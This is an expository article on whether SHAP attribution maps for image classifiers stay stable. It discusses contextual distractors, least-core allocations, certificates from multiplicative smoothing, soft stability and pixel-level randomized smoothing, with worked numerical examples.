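Adding an object to a photograph disturbs it more than noise does, and readers can see the change. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, October 2026) studies objects that lower the score for the correct class. It calls a region a contextual distractor if adding that region to the otherwise complete image lowers the score.

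Shapley values can give a distractor a positive share even when it lowers the full image's score, because it may raise the score when little else is visible. Suppose the cat in a photograph scores 9 by itself, a red marker scores 3 by itself, the two together score 8, and an empty image scores 0. The marker adds 3 if it appears first and subtracts 1 if it appears second, so its share is the average, 1. The cat's share is 7, but it would be 9 without the marker.

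Nagarajan and colleagues created this situation by training a ResNet-50 on dogs, cats and birds. They put a red marker on all of the dog pictures, 30% of the cat pictures and none of the bird pictures. On cat pictures, the marker raised the cat score when few patches were visible and lowered it when the cat was easy to recognise. They then looked for similar cases in ImageNet and found 354 for a ResNet-50 and 108 for a vision transformer. In one photograph, adding the fire to a largely visible stove reduced the score from 9.00 to 7.80, but the fire's share was positive, at 3.60.

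They compare Shapley values with the least core, another way of dividing a total in game theory. The least core looks for shares that give every group of patches at least its own score, less an allowance $\varepsilon$ that is as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every group }S.$$

If a group of genuine cat patches scores highly without the marker, the least core must give that group nearly as much as it scores, which leaves less for the marker. The fire's share fell to 0.85. On most of the marked cat pictures, Shapley values also gave the marker more than the least core did.

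Nagarajan and colleagues use "stable" in a different sense, calling an allocation stable if no group of players could do much better alone. Their main comparison is between two ways of dividing the score of the same image, so it does not measure how much a map changes when someone adds a distractor. Their natural examples also can't show how common the problem is, because they selected regions that help in weak contexts and harm in strong ones.

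It is also debatable whether the positive share is a mistake. The marker does raise the score in many composites, and the Shapley formula is supposed to average over them. But composites with few visible patches consist mostly of a fixed baseline, and a classifier's score is hardest to trust on those.

The same pictures could be used to test map stability. One would compute the map with and without the marker, using the same random subsets, and add up the shares in the cat region. In the numerical example, the cat's total should fall from 9 to 7 when the marker is added. A method that kept the cat at 9 and gave the marker −1 would also satisfy completeness, and many people would find its map clearer, but it would ignore the marker's effect when the cat is hidden.

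### What certificates guarantee

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers even untested changes. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) certifies what happens to a prediction when more of the image becomes visible. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) replaces that all-or-nothing guarantee with a probabilistic one. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies individual pixels of a map.

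| Certificate | What stays the same | Under which change | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, incremental | The class predicted from the selected patches | Adding any $r$ or fewer other patches | A smoothed classifier |
| Xue and colleagues, decremental | The class predicted from the whole image | Removing any $r$ or fewer unselected patches | A smoothed classifier |
| Jin and colleagues, soft stability | The class predicted from the selected patches, in an estimated fraction of cases | Adding up to $r$ other patches at random | Any classifier, smoothed or not |
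| Anani and colleagues | Whether a pixel is in the top $K$% | Any change to the image smaller than a radius $R$ | A smoothed map with two levels |

Only the last certificate concerns the map itself. The others treat an explanation as a selection of patches, such as the quarter with the highest SHAP shares. They ignore the sizes and signs of the shares and don't involve computing a second map. Even if the predicted class stays the same when a patch is added, SHAP could give the new image a completely different map.

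### Multiplicative smoothing

In an example Xue and colleagues use to motivate their work, a vision transformer recognised a goldfish from the quarter of the patches that SHAP ranked highest. When they added one more patch, the prediction changed to axolotl.

Checking every possible addition would take too long, so they change the classifier. Multiplicative smoothing randomly blanks out patches, keeping each with probability $\lambda$, runs the original classifier $h$ on many such images and averages the probabilities:

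$$f(x)=\mathbb E_s\bigl[h(x\odot s)\bigr].$$

Here $s$ is a random pattern of ones and zeros, and $\odot$ multiplies each patch by its one or zero.

If we add one patch to the explanation, it is visible in only a fraction $\lambda$ of these images, and the others stay exactly as they were. The average probability of a class can therefore change by at most $\lambda$. After $r$ additions, the leading class can have lost at most $r\lambda$ and the runner-up can have gained at most $r\lambda$. The prediction is safe as long as

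$$r<\frac{p_1-p_2}{2\lambda},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest probabilities.

With $\lambda=1/8$ and probabilities of 0.85 and 0.05, the certificate covers three added patches. The gap between the two probabilities can't exceed 1, so with $\lambda=1/4$ the certificate never covers more than two. Stronger guarantees require hiding more of the image, which makes the smoothed classifier less accurate.

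The smoothed classifier may also weight pixels differently from the original. Take the score $x_4+x_1x_2x_3$ and an image in which all four pixels are white, and let smoothing keep each pixel half the time. The single pixel's contribution falls from 1 to 1/2, while the contribution of the group of three falls from 1 to 1/8, because all three must be kept. With a black baseline, the exact SHAP shares change from $(1/3,1/3,1/3,1)$ to $(1/24,1/24,1/24,1/2)$, so each pixel in the group goes from a third of pixel 4's share to a twelfth. Neither the smoothed classifier's certificate nor its map carries over to the original classifier.

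### Soft stability

Jin and colleagues avoid compulsory smoothing by asking how often the prediction survives, not whether it always does. They add a random set of up to $r$ patches to the explanation, run the classifier, and repeat this $N$ times. The fraction of unchanged predictions estimates the stability rate. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$, one needs

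$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 runs, whatever the classifier and the number of patches.

One study compared LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, MFABA (another gradient method) and random selection on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a vision transformer, ResNet50 and ResNet18 as classifiers. Each photograph had 196 patches, and the explanation kept the top quarter. LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and every method beat random selection. The methods were harder to tell apart on a language model.

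This result favours SHAP, but it is more like a good insertion score than evidence that the maps are stable. As in deletion tests, LIME and SHAP would also have had an advantage over the gradient methods if they replaced pixels in the same way as the test.

The stability rate also doesn't require the explanation to produce the right class. It compares the prediction from the selected patches with the prediction after more patches are added, not with the prediction from the whole image. If the selected patches of a turtle photograph yielded "coral reef" and adding patches never changed that prediction, the rate would be 100%.

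Every possible set of up to $r$ extra patches is equally likely. With 147 unselected patches and $r=5$, nearly all sets contain exactly five. But with $r=100$, most sets contain about 73, because there are far more ways to choose half of the patches than to choose 100. The rates at large $r$ therefore describe what happens when about half of the unselected patches are added.

Jin and colleagues also use sampling to certify that no addition changes the prediction. If 59 random additions all leave it unchanged, one can be 95% confident that at most 5% of additions would change it. This result is useful but weaker than a guarantee covering every addition. For example, if the test adds at most one patch at a time and exactly one of the 147 patches would change the class, 59 random trials would miss that patch about two times in three.

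They found that mild smoothing, which keeps at least half of the patches on average, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. The gain was largest for the ResNets. With smoothing, the rate again applies to the smoothed classifier.

### Certificates for individual pixels

Anani and colleagues certify whether a pixel ranks in the top $K$% of an attribution map. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times and compute a map for each noisy copy. They label each pixel 1 if it is in the top $K$% of that map and 0 otherwise. In the final map, a pixel keeps a label if the probability of that label is above a threshold $\tau$, which is at least one half. If neither label passes the threshold, the pixel gets no label.

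The guarantee comes from the shape of the noise. A small change in the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap so much that the probability of a label can't fall sharply. A label with a probability above $\tau$ remains the more common one for every change whose Euclidean length is less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Because one estimates the probabilities from a finite number of copies, the certificate also has a small, chosen chance of being wrong.

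With noise of 0.15 and a threshold of 0.75, $R$ is about 0.10, so the certificate covers any pattern of changes, but only very small ones. In a 224-by-224 colour photograph, a single colour value can change by 26 of the 255 brightness steps, or every value can change by less than a tenth of a step if the change is spread evenly over the whole image.

The study covered 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet networks, but not SHAP. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE offered the best balance between certified pixels, localisation and a deletion score. The certification method accepts any kind of map, so one could apply it to SHAP. SHAP's sampling error would make the labels fluctuate more and leave more pixels uncertified, but the certificates would remain valid. Computing Kernel SHAP maps for 100 noisy copies of an image at the default settings would take over 10 million classifier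 runs, even with a single baseline.

A pixel is certified as important if the method reliably ranks it highly. A method that always highlighted the same region in the centre of the image would have every pixel certified as either important or unimportant, so Anani and colleagues measure localisation and deletion separately.

### When the map ought to change

Much of this work starts from the intuition that a map should stay the same when an imperceptible change to the image leaves the prediction unchanged. Lin et al. and Anani et al. both begin with examples of maps that change under these conditions. The intuition is reasonable if the classifier uses the same evidence in both images, but not every classifier does.

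Suppose a classifier takes three pixels as input, and its score is $x_1$ if pixel 3 is darker than 0.5 and $x_2$ otherwise. Pixels 1 and 2 are white, and the baseline is black.

| | Pixel 3 at 127/255 | Pixel 3 at 128/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 |
| Exact SHAP map | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Score after blackening pixel 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score after blackening pixel 2 | 1 | 0 |

The images differ by one brightness step and have the same score, but the classifier has switched from one pixel to another. The exact map changes by 0.71, giving a Lipschitz ratio of about 180. By any of the usual standards this is a very unstable map, and it is right to change. (It still gives pixel 1 half of the credit in the second image, because the score depends on pixel 1 whenever the black baseline replaces pixel 3.)

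Noise smoothing would give both images a map of about $(0.75,0.25,0)$. This map is far more stable, but it no longer shows the switch. In the first image, it gives a quarter of the credit to the second pixel, which has no effect on the score there. The random-weights test in the previous section also requires a map to change, on a larger scale.

The same check works on a real network. Suppose a slight alteration to a photograph moves most of a map's total from a horse's head to its legs. The tester first rules out sampling error by using the same background and random subsets for both versions. The tester then replaces the head in each version with a filler that wasn't used to compute the maps, records how far the score falls, and repeats this with the legs. If the head matters much more before the alteration and the legs matter much more after it, the map reflects a real change in how the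 network responds. If the replacements have the same effect in both versions, the instability comes from the explanation method. The map is stable but wrong if it stays the same when the effects change.
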